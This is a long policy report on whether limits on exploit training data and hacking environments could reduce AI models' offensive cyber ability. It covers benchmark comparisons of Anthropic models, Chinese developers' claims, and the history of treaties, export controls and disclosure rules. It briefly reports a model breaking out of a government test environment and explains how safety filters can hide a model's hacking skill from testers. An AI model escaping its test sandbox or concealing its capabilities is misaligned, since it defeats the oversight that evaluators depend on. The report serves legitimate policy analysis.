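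Comparing Opus 5 with Mythos Preview gives an idea of how long a limit might delay gains in hacking ability. With occasional prompts to keep trying, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 steps on ExploitBench in the spring, slightly fewer than Opus 5's 10.14. If Mythos Preview had hacking practice and Opus 5 had none, then on this test Anthropic needed about three and a half months of general progress to make up for the lack of practice. The July runs allowed more time per attempt, but this probably mattered little, because Opus 4.8 scored nearly the same under both sets of rules. Mythos Preview's lead lasted longer on two other tests, where Opus 5 had not yet matched its 70.8% on Firefox or its 12 complete takeovers on OSS-Fuzz.

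Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview at ordinary break-ins. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran an early version of Opus 5 on three cyber ranges, and Anthropic reprints its findings. On a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", Opus 5 completed the whole attack in eight of ten attempts, similar to both Mythos models. On a harder version with anti-virus software and other basic protections, it reached step 22 of 23, the furthest of any model so far, but completed fewer steps on average than the other two. On a simulated industrial plant, it completed more steps on average than Mythos 5 but fewer than Mythos Preview, the only model to have finished that range.

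The institute builds these ranges around weaknesses that are common in real organisations, such as outdated software, bad settings and reused passwords. Exploiting them takes persistence and general knowledge more than the ability to invent a new browser exploit. So even if hacking practice gives Mythos 5 its advantage in exploit development, a small company with poor security would have been about as exposed to Opus 5 as to Mythos 5. But the ranges had no human defenders and the model started with access to the network, so the results are weaker evidence about well-defended targets.

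Anthropic's statement covers only deliberate training on security tasks. Opus 5's pretraining text also came partly from the public web, up to May 2026, and very likely included writeups and published exploits, perhaps even for the flaws in these tests. Some of the training text came from other models, which Anthropic does not name. If any of it came from a Mythos model working on code, Opus 5 could have gained some hacking skill from it. The comparison therefore provides evidence about hacking environments but almost none about a ban on exploit text.

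The gap between the two product lines has since widened. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports in its summary that the new model matches or beats Mythos 5 at hacking and substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost every hacking test. Mythos 5.1 is also better than Mythos 5 at most other things, so the wider gap too could come from general progress, hacking practice or both.

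### Size, safeguards and changing tests

The most obvious alternative explanation for Mythos 5's advantage is size. Anthropic does not publish how many weights its models have, but Mythos 5 costs twice as much to use as Opus 5, and thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* attributes the higher price to its being larger than the Opus models. Sonnet 5, from a still cheaper line, produced no complete exploits on ExploitBench, while Opus 5 produced 99. A larger model may simply be better at the long chains of reasoning common in exploit development, where one mistake ruins the result. *Claude Opus 5*, also by thezvi, attributes Opus 5's weaker offensive performance partly to Anthropic avoiding the relevant training. Both causes could be at work, and the published scores can't separate them.

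Safeguards can hide a model's hacking skill. Anthropic found that turning on filters that detect and block hacking requests cut Opus 4.8's score on CyberGym from 78.8% to 1.0% and Opus 4.7's from 73.1% to 7.1%. Claude Fable 5 is a public version of Mythos 5 with the same weights. When its filters detect a hacking request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 at hacking. A tester who knew only the public product could easily conclude that the underlying model had much less hacking skill than it does.

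If an agreement judged compliance by testing released products, a developer could train a model on any amount of hacking material, add filters, and pass, even though the filters would not stop anyone who had the weights.

The tests also change between releases. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, Anthropic published scores in June of 16.6% for Opus 4.8 and 36.7% for Mythos 5, according to Epoch AI. In the July card, which used nine of the benchmark's challenges, the same models scored 24.4% and 47.0%. The change in test conditions raised scores by eight to ten points, about as much as the difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. ExploitGym shrank from 898 flaws to 869 between May and July. In the July runs, each model also judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw, so a model that judged itself more leniently would have scored higher.

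Comparisons within one card are more reliable than comparisons between cards, because Anthropic ran the models under more similar conditions. In two different tests from a single card, Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws but further behind at exploiting them. This pattern is therefore probably real, but its cause is much less certain.

### Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Chinese developers claim to have gone further than Anthropic did with Opus 4.7. Ding and Anderson report in Bloomberg (November 2026) that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it that month, and that Moonshot AI took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The releases followed a government proposal to ban exports of AI tools capable of certain attacks, so both companies had a commercial reason to say their models were worse at hacking.

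Bloomberg's account does not explain how either company did it. The article quotes Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, who calls stripping offensive material from training a good though imperfect way to make open models less useful to attackers. This is an outside expert's view of the method in general, not a description of what Tencent did. There is slightly more evidence for Moonshot, which made its own unverified comparison of a product with and without cyber training material.

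Tencent could have filtered hacking text out of the pretraining data, skipped hacking practice, used an unlearning method on the finished model, or trained the model to refuse. Any of these could lower its score on a hacking test, but they differ greatly in how long the reduction would last once somebody had the weights. Refusals are the weakest option, as OpenAI's work on gpt-oss-120b showed. Skipping hacking practice would deny the model the skill that practice adds, but an attacker could supply the practice later. Filtering the pretraining text would have the most lasting effect, but there is less evidence on how well it works for hacking than there is for the other methods.

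It is also unclear how much skill there was to remove. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, was already weaker at exploits than the leading American models. Yet Ding and Anderson mention that it broke out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute. A model can therefore score poorly on exploit benchmarks and still get past a real barrier, and Kimi K3.1 Pro might do the same even if its benchmark score is lower.

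Other Chinese developers took different precautions. Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest Qwen model. Z.AI reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the weights. Neither precaution requires a company to give up training material. If reduced training worked as well as Bloomberg's headline examples imply, Alibaba would have had less reason to withhold its weights, although it may also have wanted to protect its business.

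Independent testers with the weights could check whether Tencent removed Hy4's hacking skill or only hid it, even without knowing the method. They could fine-tune Hy4 on a few hundred recorded contest sessions, as the Amazon team did with the Qwen3 models, and give the same training to a model of similar general ability whose hacking skill nobody had tried to reduce. If Hy4 quickly caught up with the other model, Tencent had probably only hidden the skill. If it stayed well behind, the company would have the first good evidence that a developer can remove hacking skill from a strong coding model and keep it from returning.

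## What earlier treaties and export controls on hacking tools achieved

Tencent and Moonshot AI released their less capable hacking models while China's government was consulting on a draft ban on exporting some AI attack tools. The draft is the latest of several attempts to control hacking tools by law. Two treaties make it an offence to produce or supply such tools for criminal use, and since 2013 a group of exporting states has required licences for some foreign sales. None of these rules limits what a developer may train a model on, but they are the best evidence of what governments will agree to and what goes wrong when researchers and companies have to comply.

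### Tools made for crime

The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, usually known as the Budapest Convention, opened for signature in 2001 and now has about eighty members, including the United States, Japan and nearly all of Europe, but not China, Russia or India. Members must outlaw breaking into computers, intercepting private data, and damaging data or systems. Under Article 6, they must also make it a crime to produce, sell, import or distribute a device, including a computer program, "designed or adapted primarily" for committing one of these offences. The article treats passwords and access codes in much the same way.

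The person must also intend that somebody use the tool for one of the offences. A separate paragraph protects people who make or share such tools for other reasons, such as authorised testing. According to the convention's explanatory report, the drafters considered covering only tools made exclusively for crime, but thought this would be too hard to prove in court. They also rejected covering every tool that a criminal might use, and compromised on tools made "primarily" for crime.

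Members can opt out of most of Article 6, as long as they still criminalise trade in passwords and access codes. The United States opted out for tools whose main purpose is to damage data or systems.

Ana's proof of concept for the telescope program is a computer program that exploits a flaw, but she wrote it to get the flaw repaired. Her writeup is prose, so it is probably not a device at all. An AI developer who copies both into a training set wants a model that is better at programming or security work. The developer may know that some customers will misuse the finished model, for example to break into a library, but does not intend them to. Article 6 therefore does not restrict collecting, selling or using training data unless somebody involved has a criminal purpose.

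The article would cover a person who fine-tunes an open model on Exploit-DB and sells it on a criminal forum as a hacking tool. The crime would be supplying the tool, and the training set would only help prove the seller's intent.

British law goes further than the convention requires. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply an "article" in the belief that someone is likely to use it for computer crime. The term includes electronic data, so a training set could count, and a prosecutor would not need to show that the supplier wanted a crime to happen. But the offence still depends on what the supplier believes, and a firm selling hacking environments to a well-known AI developer would have little reason to think its customer was planning a break-in.

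National police and courts enforce the convention through their own laws. In 2018 a British court jailed Goncalo Esteves for two years. He had run a website where criminals could check whether antivirus programs would detect their malware, and had sold software to disguise it. In Germany, a 2007 law based on Article 6 worried people with no connection to crime, and some developers took their security tools offline. The editor of the computing magazine *iX* reported himself to prosecutors for distributing such tools on a disc, but they declined to charge him. In 2009 Germany's Constitutional Court resolved most of the uncertainty by interpreting the law to cover only programs written or modified for a criminal purpose.

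Metasploit and Exploit-DB remained public throughout, so the convention did little to reduce the supply of exploit data, though that was not its aim. The German experience suggests that a vague rule can discourage legitimate work even when prosecutors have no interest in pursuing it.

The newer UN Convention against Cybercrime, which Russia proposed, repeats this approach almost word for word. Its Article 11 uses the same "primarily" test, requires the same criminal intent and protects authorised testing. Security researchers had asked for a firm exemption for good-faith research, but the final text mostly leaves this to national law.

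The General Assembly adopted the UN cybercrime convention in December 2024, and about seventy states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. China, Russia and the European Union signed, but the United States did not. The convention binds only states that ratify it, and it takes effect ninety days after the fortieth ratification. At the end of 2025 it was far short of that number. The UN's convention against organised crime, which also needed forty ratifications, took effect almost three years after its signing ceremony. At that pace the new convention would take effect in 2028.

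### The Wassenaar entry on intrusion software

Export controls can cover a sale without proof of criminal intent. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states, including Russia but not China, that agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods. It is not a treaty, and each member writes the lists into its own law and decides for itself whether to grant a licence.

In December 2013 the members added *intrusion software* to the dual-use list. Britain proposed the entry because activists and journalists had shown that European companies were selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. The definition covers software designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a computer's "protective countermeasures", which are techniques for running code safely, such as a *sandbox* that confines a program so that it cannot affect the rest of the computer. The software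 must also extract data, change data, or make a program run instructions from outside.

The entry controls the systems that build, deliver or command intrusion software, and the "technology" (specialised information) for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. With commercial spyware, the operator's control console needs a licence but the program on the victim's phone does not. This exclusion was meant to let security researchers keep exchanging malware samples.

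General notes to the Wassenaar lists exempt anything "in the public domain", meaning anything that people can pass on without restriction. Copyright alone does not remove the exemption. Exploit-DB qualifies because its licence lets anyone copy and share the collection.

Governments have enforced these controls, but unevenly. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general export licence of the spyware company Hacking Team, which then had to apply separately for sales outside the European Union. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group over an alleged unlicensed sale of spyware to Turkey. But licensing restrains exports only if governments are willing to refuse licences. In 2022 Greece acknowledged licensing the export of Predator spyware to Madagascar, a country with a poor human rights record.

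### The American draft and its critics

The United States published its draft version of the entry in May 2015. The draft would have required a licence to send the controlled items anywhere but Canada, with very few exceptions. The Commerce Department said it would normally refuse licences for products with zero-day capabilities. It interpreted controlled technology to include "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers", which could cover much private exploit data.

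Under the draft, an American researcher who found a way out of a browser's sandbox might have needed a licence to report it to a software maker in Norway, because the report would explain how to develop the attack. Sharing the report with a foreign colleague in the same American office could also have counted as an export. Publishing the attack would have required no licence, because public information was exempt. The draft therefore made it harder to report a flaw privately, which is the safest way to handle it, than to publish it, which is the riskiest.

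The department received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because its engineers discussed vulnerabilities across borders every day. Penetration-testing companies objected that their commercial products would need licences while free tools that did the same job would not.

Other members' versions of the entry were already causing problems. HP withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo in 2015 because it was unsure how Japan's rules applied. That year a British student, Grant Willcox, left some of the exploits out of his published dissertation and gave the Wassenaar rules as one reason. Publication was supposed to be exempt, so his decision shows how a control can reduce the supply of public exploit data even when it doesn't legally cover that data. These two cases don't show how much research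 people abandoned overall.

The American government dropped the draft and returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for *vulnerability disclosure* or *cyber incident response*. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. Cyber incident response means giving the people responsible for dealing with an attack the information they need. They also exempted some software that only delivers updates.

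The later American rule, which took effect in March 2022 and was revised that May, is much milder than the 2015 draft. Its License Exception ACE lets exporters send the controlled items to most countries without applying for a licence. The exception doesn't cover embargoed countries or most government customers in countries that the US government considers a security concern. Private customers in some of those countries, including China and Russia, qualify only in limited cases, such as vulnerability disclosure. Exporters cannot use the exception if they have reason to know that someone will use the item to attack a system without permission.

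The United States took more than eight years to turn the Wassenaar entry into a working rule. Most of the delay came from trying to separate ordinary defensive work from the spyware trade, even though the entry covered a fairly narrow category of products. A limit on AI training material would have to make a similar distinction for material that is much more widely used.

### Would a training set or environment need a licence?

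The Wassenaar entry on intrusion software could cover some AI training material, though nobody wrote it with that in mind. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains how the general rules might apply to AI but does not discuss this entry. Training data could count as controlled technology, because that term covers technical data such as models, plans and instructions. But the data must be "required", meaning it specifically helps a controlled product achieve the performance or function that the list describes. General machine-learning methods usually fail this test because they have many other uses.

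A dataset selected and labelled for one purpose is more likely to pass this test. A web collection that happens to contain Ana's writeup is not specific to intrusion software, but a private collection of worked examples on escaping browser sandboxes might be. The table applies the definitions to material that a company sends abroad. No court or licensing authority appears to have tested these readings.

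| Material sent abroad | Likely treatment under the Wassenaar text |
|---|---|
| Private exploit for the telescope program | Outside, because it defeats no protective countermeasure |
| Environment that rewards crashing a program | Probably outside, because a crash alone does not run outside instructions |
| Private browser exploit, without an explanation | Probably outside, because the entry does not control intrusion software itself |
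| Private explanation of how to build that exploit | Probably controlled as technology |
| The same explanation after unrestricted publication | Exempt |
| Program specially designed to build such exploits automatically | Probably controlled |

The entry therefore misses a lot of useful training material. Few student contests or simple web flaws involve the protections named in the definition, and the entry probably wouldn't cover Xiaomi's crash tasks either. It is aimed at advanced attacks, where the filtering experiments suggested that removing knowledge was most likely to work.

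Chen and colleagues' training examples combined exploit code with a much larger amount of a stronger model's reasoning. If the examples were private and dealt with browser protections, the distinction between an exploit and an explanation might also lead an authority to require a licence for the reasoning but, oddly, not for the finished code. An exporter could argue that the code also shows how to build the attack. If the authority agreed, more of the dataset would need a licence.

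A hacking environment built around a modern browser is harder to classify. It contains the target and a checker, while the model writes the exploit. An authority could argue that the package is specially designed to generate intrusion software, especially if the seller advertises it for that purpose. The seller could reasonably reply that it is a testing ground and that the customer wants to train a model to repair browsers, since the same program can serve either purpose. The exemption for vulnerability disclosure would not settle this, because training a model is different from reporting a flaw to someone who will fix it.

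Whether a sale needs an export licence depends as much on where the material goes as on how it is classified. An American company that sells a private environment to an American AI developer is not exporting it, although giving foreign employees access could still count as an export. A developer that builds its own environments and uses them in its own country needs no licence either. Selling controlled exploit technology from an American company to a Chinese developer would probably require one, since License Exception ACE would be unlikely to cover the sale. The existing rules could therefore hinder some trade in high-grade private material but could not stop either country from training a model on its own supply.

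Authorities would also struggle to notice violations, because a training set can cross a border in an ordinary encrypted upload. SIPRI points out that transfers of software and data are much less visible than shipments of goods, so enforcement depends on investigations and specialised audits. Some researchers and companies may not realise that they are exporters.

SIPRI suggests adding list entries for particularly sensitive AI technologies, with technical parameters that make training data easier to classify. An entry for hacking environments could specify what protections the target has and whether the package includes an automatic checker for working attacks. Such an entry would be clearer than stretching the 2013 wording. But Wassenaar decisions need consensus, and disputes with Russia have blocked many additions since 2022. Several Western members have since introduced new controls outside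 the arrangement. They could do the same for hacking environments, but those controls would still leave out China.

### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. Of these, 23 are in AI and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. The proposal is MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), known in English as Announcement 48. According to the Beijing law firm JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), the proposal would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17.

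One of China's proposed export bans covers AI that generates malicious code, adapts it to evade defences and automatically produces variants that avoid detection. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the ban would apply only to technology that meets certain technical thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI-assisted vulnerability discovery would need a licence if it meets specified benchmarks. This distinction resembles the one between attack and defence that the American draft handled badly. Finding flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, so China proposes to review those exports instead of banning them.

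According to the state-run newspaper Global Times, a ministry spokesperson warned that non-state actors or malicious organisations could use such tools to threaten national security and "the shared security of humanity". Preventing such misuse is close to the purpose of an international limit. But the hacking entries apply to attack and discovery technology, and none of the AI entries that Akin lists mentions exploit datasets or hacking environments.

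The draft does include rules about training data, for a different reason. It would ban exporting large models as services if they were trained on China's "core data", and require licences for those trained on "important data". The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes important data as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. An unpublished list of flaws in China's electricity grid could plausibly qualify, but Ana's writeup would not, however much a model learned from it.

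Of all the instruments, these entries come closest to regulating a model by the data it was trained on. They show that a government is willing to attach legal consequences to training data even when the data never leaves the country. An agreement on exploit data could do the same.

The agreement should not copy the exemption for small amounts, though. JT&N explains that no licence is needed if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data and three other conditions hold. The data must not substantially improve core research and development in the field concerned, the developer must take security measures, and the model's output must not reproduce the data. A separate exemption covers important data that is lawfully available to the public.

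For exploit data, 0.1% would be an enormous allowance. Xiaomi trained its larger model on 30 trillion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 30 billion. Chen and colleagues' entire training set was about 30 million tokens, a thousandth of that allowance. The condition about research capability might still cover a harmful dataset, but an inspector would have to measure what the data contributed, which is much harder than counting tokens.

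A third group of entries covers the core technology of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, models with at least two trillion weights, and models that rank in the world's top ten on certain measures. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, lists this technology as the weights, source code, intermediate copies of the model and technology for improving training. A private hacking environment might count as technology for improving training, though this is a generous reading that no published guidance supports. The small models in the training experiments would be far below the size thresholds, so these entries would be a poor way to control hacking practice in general.

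Several exemptions reduce the draft's reach. The controls would not cover AI technology that is already public through open-source release or academic publication. For the first open-source release of restricted technology, MOFCOM proposes automatic licences, which would let the export proceed once the company had reported it. Akin says these licences would be available for restricted AI technologies but not banned ones. Foreign customers could also keep using restricted models through apps and online services, because the developer would not hand over the underlying technology.

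ChinaTalk points out that the public-domain exemption gives companies a reason to release large models before the rule becomes final, since technology that is already published would be exempt. The same could apply to a tool for finding vulnerabilities, and perhaps to a malicious-code generator, although other Chinese laws might prevent its publication. A consultation period meant to improve the rule could therefore increase the amount of material the rule cannot cover.

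### Registration before the rule is final

One part of Announcement 48, a registration requirement, took effect immediately. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before transferring any of the 40 technologies abroad, and they must do so until the revised catalogue takes effect. MOFCOM requires registration when a company transfers ownership of a technology to a foreign recipient, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and it can add other situations. The requirement also covers deals that had begun but were not complete on 16 October.

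Exporters have to provide information about the recipient, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected price. JT&N stresses that registration is not a licence application and that the proposed bans are not yet in force. Companies decide for themselves whether the draft covers their technology, so a developer could easily hide an export by deciding that it doesn't. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such a scheme in earlier revisions of the catalogue, and thinks Beijing wants better information before deciding what to license.

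A similar register could be a useful first step for hacking environments, because nobody knows how many private ones exist or who buys them. It would be less disruptive than a ban and would show regulators which companies regularly trade in this material. But it would mostly record honest sellers, and it would miss environments that AI developers build for themselves unless the duty to register covered production as well as sales.

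Comments on the draft revision closed on 15 November, and JT&N still described it as a draft two days later, so it is too early to judge what the controls will achieve. The draft does not require Chinese companies to change how they train models for use in China.

China has also used the catalogue as leverage over countries that depend on its technology, according to ChinaTalk, with recent additions covering rare earths and battery materials. The Straits Times reports that Beijing added algorithms in 2020 after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business. Other governments may therefore see the hacking entries as a bargaining tool, even if China's concern about misuse is sincere. They would have little reason to give up their own training material in return for a rule that only stops China from selling to them.

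### Why controls spare public material

The Wassenaar lists and China's draft both exempt public material. The criminal treaties have no such exemption, but their intent test protects most people who publish exploits for research or defence. These rules therefore have little effect on Exploit-DB, old contest writeups, or the copies of both that companies have already downloaded. Together, these sources make up most of the exploit text that can be counted.

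Governments have practical reasons for these exemptions. A licence officer can check who will receive a private product but can't do the same for a public file, which anyone can download. Defenders also use public material, so a country that blocked its own researchers from reading it would probably harm them more than it harmed foreign attackers who already had copies. China's separate rules on reporting vulnerabilities restrict some publication, but they apply before the information has spread.

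Free speech protections are another obstacle, especially in the United States. In 1999, a federal appeals panel held in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, a case about encryption, that source code could be protected speech. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before they did. The decision is not binding, and exploits differ from encryption software in important ways. Still, an American ban on publishing writeups would almost certainly face a constitutional challenge.

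Requiring developers to filter public exploits out of their training data would avoid some of these problems, because publishing exploits would stay legal. But the rule would restrict how a lawful company uses a public document inside its own data centre, which none of the earlier instruments does. Export controls regulate transfers, and the criminal treaties cover acts done for a harmful purpose.

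Private hacking environments fit the existing approach better. They are bought and sold, many are not public, and good ones are still expensive to make. States could license their sale across borders without making anyone take down a blog post. But the public-domain exemption would have to be redesigned, because it currently would let an owner release a controlled environment for free, as Ullah and colleagues did with their 428 rebuilt flaws, and foreign developers could then download it without a licence.

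## What limits on publishing exploits did to attackers and defenders

Export controls don't cover public exploits, but governments and companies have sometimes limited their publication. China has restricted it by law since 2021. GitHub, the main website for sharing code, once removed an exploit that researchers wanted to study, and Microsoft stopped sending sample attack code to some security companies. These limits concerned attacks rather than AI training, but they show who loses access to exploits and who keeps it when a government or company restricts them.

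### The dispute over full disclosure

Ana told the maker of the telescope program about the flaw and published her code only after the patch came out. Security researchers call this *coordinated disclosure*. Under *full disclosure*, she would have published everything immediately, and the company would have learned of the flaw when everyone else did.

The main argument for full disclosure is that it pressures software makers to fix flaws. Customers who don't know about a flaw can't demand a patch, so the maker can put off the work. Publication also lets administrators switch off a vulnerable program, or run the exploit against their own systems to see whether they are exposed. And secrecy doesn't protect anyone from criminals who have already found the flaw.

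Opponents reply that most users can do little before a patch exists, while a ready-made exploit lets people with few skills carry out attacks they could never have developed. Dark Reading's 2024 commentary *An Argument for Coordinated Disclosure of New Exploits* adds that researchers race to publish first because it brings them attention and job offers. It argues that they should hold exploits back until organisations have had time to patch.

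Deadlines became the usual compromise. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has long given makers 90 days to produce a patch, after which it publishes the details even if the flaw is unpatched. The threat of publication pushes companies to act, so the policy works best when Project Zero never has to publish an unpatched flaw. This makes the benefit harder to measure than the harm, because a patch that a company rushed out to meet the deadline looks like any other.

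### What happens after exploit code appears

Few flaws get a public exploit, but those that do usually get one quickly. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) tracks 75,807 CVE entries over six years and reports public exploits for 3,164. The median delay was two days, although the average was 91 because some exploits arrived much later. A rule on publishing exploits would therefore have to bind researchers in advance, since an order to take code down would usually come too late. The security company Tenable more recently found public proof-of-concept exploits for 2.6% of the 63,862 flaws disclosed between January 2024 and September 2025. Exploit Intel's higher share, up to 15%, probably reflects a longer period and more sources.

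The best-known measurements of how attacks change after exploit code is published come from the Cyentia Institute, a research firm. The first volume of its series *Prioritization to Prediction* (2018) reported that attackers were seven times as likely to exploit a flaw if exploit code existed, and that detected attacks rose fivefold when the code came out.

Volume 7 of *Prioritization to Prediction* covers almost 60,000 flaws that entered the CVE catalogue from 2017 to 2020. Kenna Security, which sells software for deciding what to patch first, commissioned the study and supplied patching records from nearly 500 organisations. Fortinet, a firewall maker, supplied records of attacks. Exploit code existed for 6.5% of the flaws, attackers had exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups. So attackers had exploited about 20% of the flaws with exploit code and 2.6% of those without.

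Among flaws that attackers exploited, those with exploit code drew almost 15 times as much attack activity as those without, across six times as many organisations. For flaws that allow remote code execution, the difference was nearly thirtyfold. Attacks came 98 days earlier on average when exploit code came out before the patch than when the patch came first. An earlier volume, which Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* (2020) summarises, put the difference at 47 days, based on 473 exploited flaws. The Cyentia analysts warn against reading much into either number, because the gap widens the longer they follow the flaws.

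Early exploit code did not appear to help defenders. Organisations took an average of 63 days to fix flaws whose exploits came before a patch and 53 days to fix the others. Security companies also took longer to produce *signatures*, the patterns their products use to recognise an attack. The analysts concluded that publishing exploits before patches helps attackers more than defenders, and suggested that publishing them at all might do so.

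These comparisons can't establish how much of the harm publication caused. A flaw that lets strangers take over a popular mail server attracts both criminals and researchers because it is so useful to an attacker. Criminals might have exploited it heavily even if nobody had published a PoC. Comparing only remote code execution flaws makes the flaws more alike, but it doesn't account for how many people use the software.

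Attacks may also be the cause of exploit code rather than its effect. The security company Duo pointed out that the earlier study counted attackers' own code as exploit code, along with researchers' PoCs and defenders' tests. If criminals are already using a flaw when the software's maker learns of it, their exploit code exists before the patch. The data may also be skewed because signatures are easier to write with a public exploit to work from, so sensors may miss many attacks that use unpublished methods.

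The patching result is also weaker than it looks. The analysts counted days from when the CVE entry appeared, and a flaw whose exploit came first might not have had a patch by then. The ten extra days could be time spent waiting for one. Volume 7 measured how quickly customers installed patches, so it did not test the main argument for full disclosure, which is that it makes companies write patches sooner.

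Other data also leave some doubt about coordinated disclosure. In 2023 Patrick McDaniel of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and his co-authors traced attacks on 63 flaws with an internet telescope, a set of decoy addresses that records what strangers send to them. They found that coordinated disclosure worked less well across different software makers than earlier research had suggested. An organisation that publishes many exploits could get much better evidence by randomly choosing which to release with the patch and which to release two months later, then comparing the attacks.

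Published code probably still adds to mass attacks, because criminals can copy it into their tools with almost no effort. But about two-thirds of the exploited flaws in volume 7 had no known exploit code, so even a perfect ban on publishing proof-of-concept code would have left attackers many flaws to exploit.

### China's reporting rules and domestic contests

A restriction may simply move knowledge of flaws from the public to whoever enforces it. China's rules are the best test of this, because the government that enforces them has its own hackers.

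China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities took effect in September 2021. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) explains that companies doing business in China must report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. Researchers may not publish details before a patch is available unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry, and they may not release proof-of-concept code. The translation in *Dragon Tails* (Scott, Bracket and colleagues, 2022) is somewhat narrower. It forbids supplying tools made to exploit flaws "in activities that endanger network security", which might leave room for defensive work, though a cautious researcher would probably not rely on that.

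If the telescope program came from a company covered by these rules, Ana's private report would reach the Chinese government within two days, probably before anyone had written a patch. The ministry passes reports to the national emergency response centre, which runs its own vulnerability database. Cary and Del Rosso found that the database's partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and a contractor with ties to military hacking. After the rules took effect, organisations that carry out attacks could see more flaws, but the database published fewer. In 2022 it almost entirely stopped publishing flaws in industrial control systems. Cary and Del Rosso think the database's operators were probably waiting for patches.

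The Ministry of State Security also collects flaws directly. It runs another database and requires 151 partner companies to contribute to it. Cary and Del Rosso estimate that these companies provide at least 1,955 flaws a year, including at least 141 of critical severity.

There is less evidence that the 2021 rules led to more attacks. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state groups were using more zero-days and called this a likely result of the rules. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) treated that report as near-confirmation of earlier fears. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. They also cite research from 2017 suggesting that, before the 2021 rules, state security was already holding back critical flaws from publication so that its hackers could use them.

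Other governments also keep flaws secret. In the United States, officials decide case by case whether to tell a product's maker about a flaw an agency has found. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* describes this process as generally favouring disclosure. The more important difference is that American researchers can report a flaw to the product's maker without the government receiving a copy of the report.

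Many people expected the rules to discourage Chinese researchers from reporting flaws to foreign companies. Scott and colleagues looked for a drop in how often Microsoft, Apple, VMware, F5 and Red Hat publicly credited Chinese researchers for reporting flaws. They checked three dates: when the reporting requirement was first drafted in July 2020, when the rules were published in July 2021, and when they took effect that September.

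Only Microsoft's data showed a clear fall at any of these dates. Credits to Chinese organisations dropped from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July. From July on, they averaged about 11 a month, 61% below the roughly 27 that a statistical model predicted. Nearly the whole fall came from one firm, Qihoo 360, which the United States had put on a trade restriction list on 5 June 2020, so the American sanction may have contributed more to the fall than the Chinese rules did. Credits without an identifiable country rose by a similar amount, so some researchers may have kept reporting flaws but stopped taking public credit. Scott and colleagues describe their analysis as a proof of concept, and it gives little support to the idea that the Chinese rules cut the flow of reports abroad.

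The rules, or at least the attitude behind them, affected one famous case. In November 2021 a researcher at Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used in a huge number of programs, and reported it privately to the project's volunteer maintainers, as is normal in coordinated disclosure. A month later the ministry suspended Alibaba's cloud business from a government information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because the company had not told the ministry promptly. The legal basis for the suspension is unclear.

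China's contest policy moved exploits in the same direction. Chinese teams used to dominate foreign contests such as Pwn2Own, where hackers win prizes for breaking into current products and the makers then repair the flaws. In 2017 the Ministry of Public Security stopped researchers from travelling to these events, and by 2018 Chinese teams no longer took part. The head of Qihoo 360 said at the time that vulnerabilities "should stay in China". Another company, Beijing Chaitin, said it would prioritize submitting flaws to the state security database. According to War on the Rocks' *From World Champions to State Assets*, China's hacking operations depend on a fairly small pool of elite civilians to find important flaws, so keeping even a few dozen people at home could matter a lot.

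Domestic contests in China replaced foreign ones. Scott and colleagues cite an MIT Technology Review investigation into how China used a prize-winning iPhone exploit against the Uyghurs, a persecuted minority. The Chinese government also backs the Robot Hacking Games, competitions to automate finding, exploiting and patching flaws (Cary, 2021, *Robot Hacking Games*). The reports and contest entries would make valuable private training material for an AI developer, but the public evidence does not show whether any developer has received them.

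### GitHub's takedown and Microsoft's partner programme

Private companies can restrict exploits too, and GitHub is in the best position to do it. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) shows that between 2006 and 2010 most new exploits appeared on Exploit-DB, but GitHub has been the leading source since 2018.

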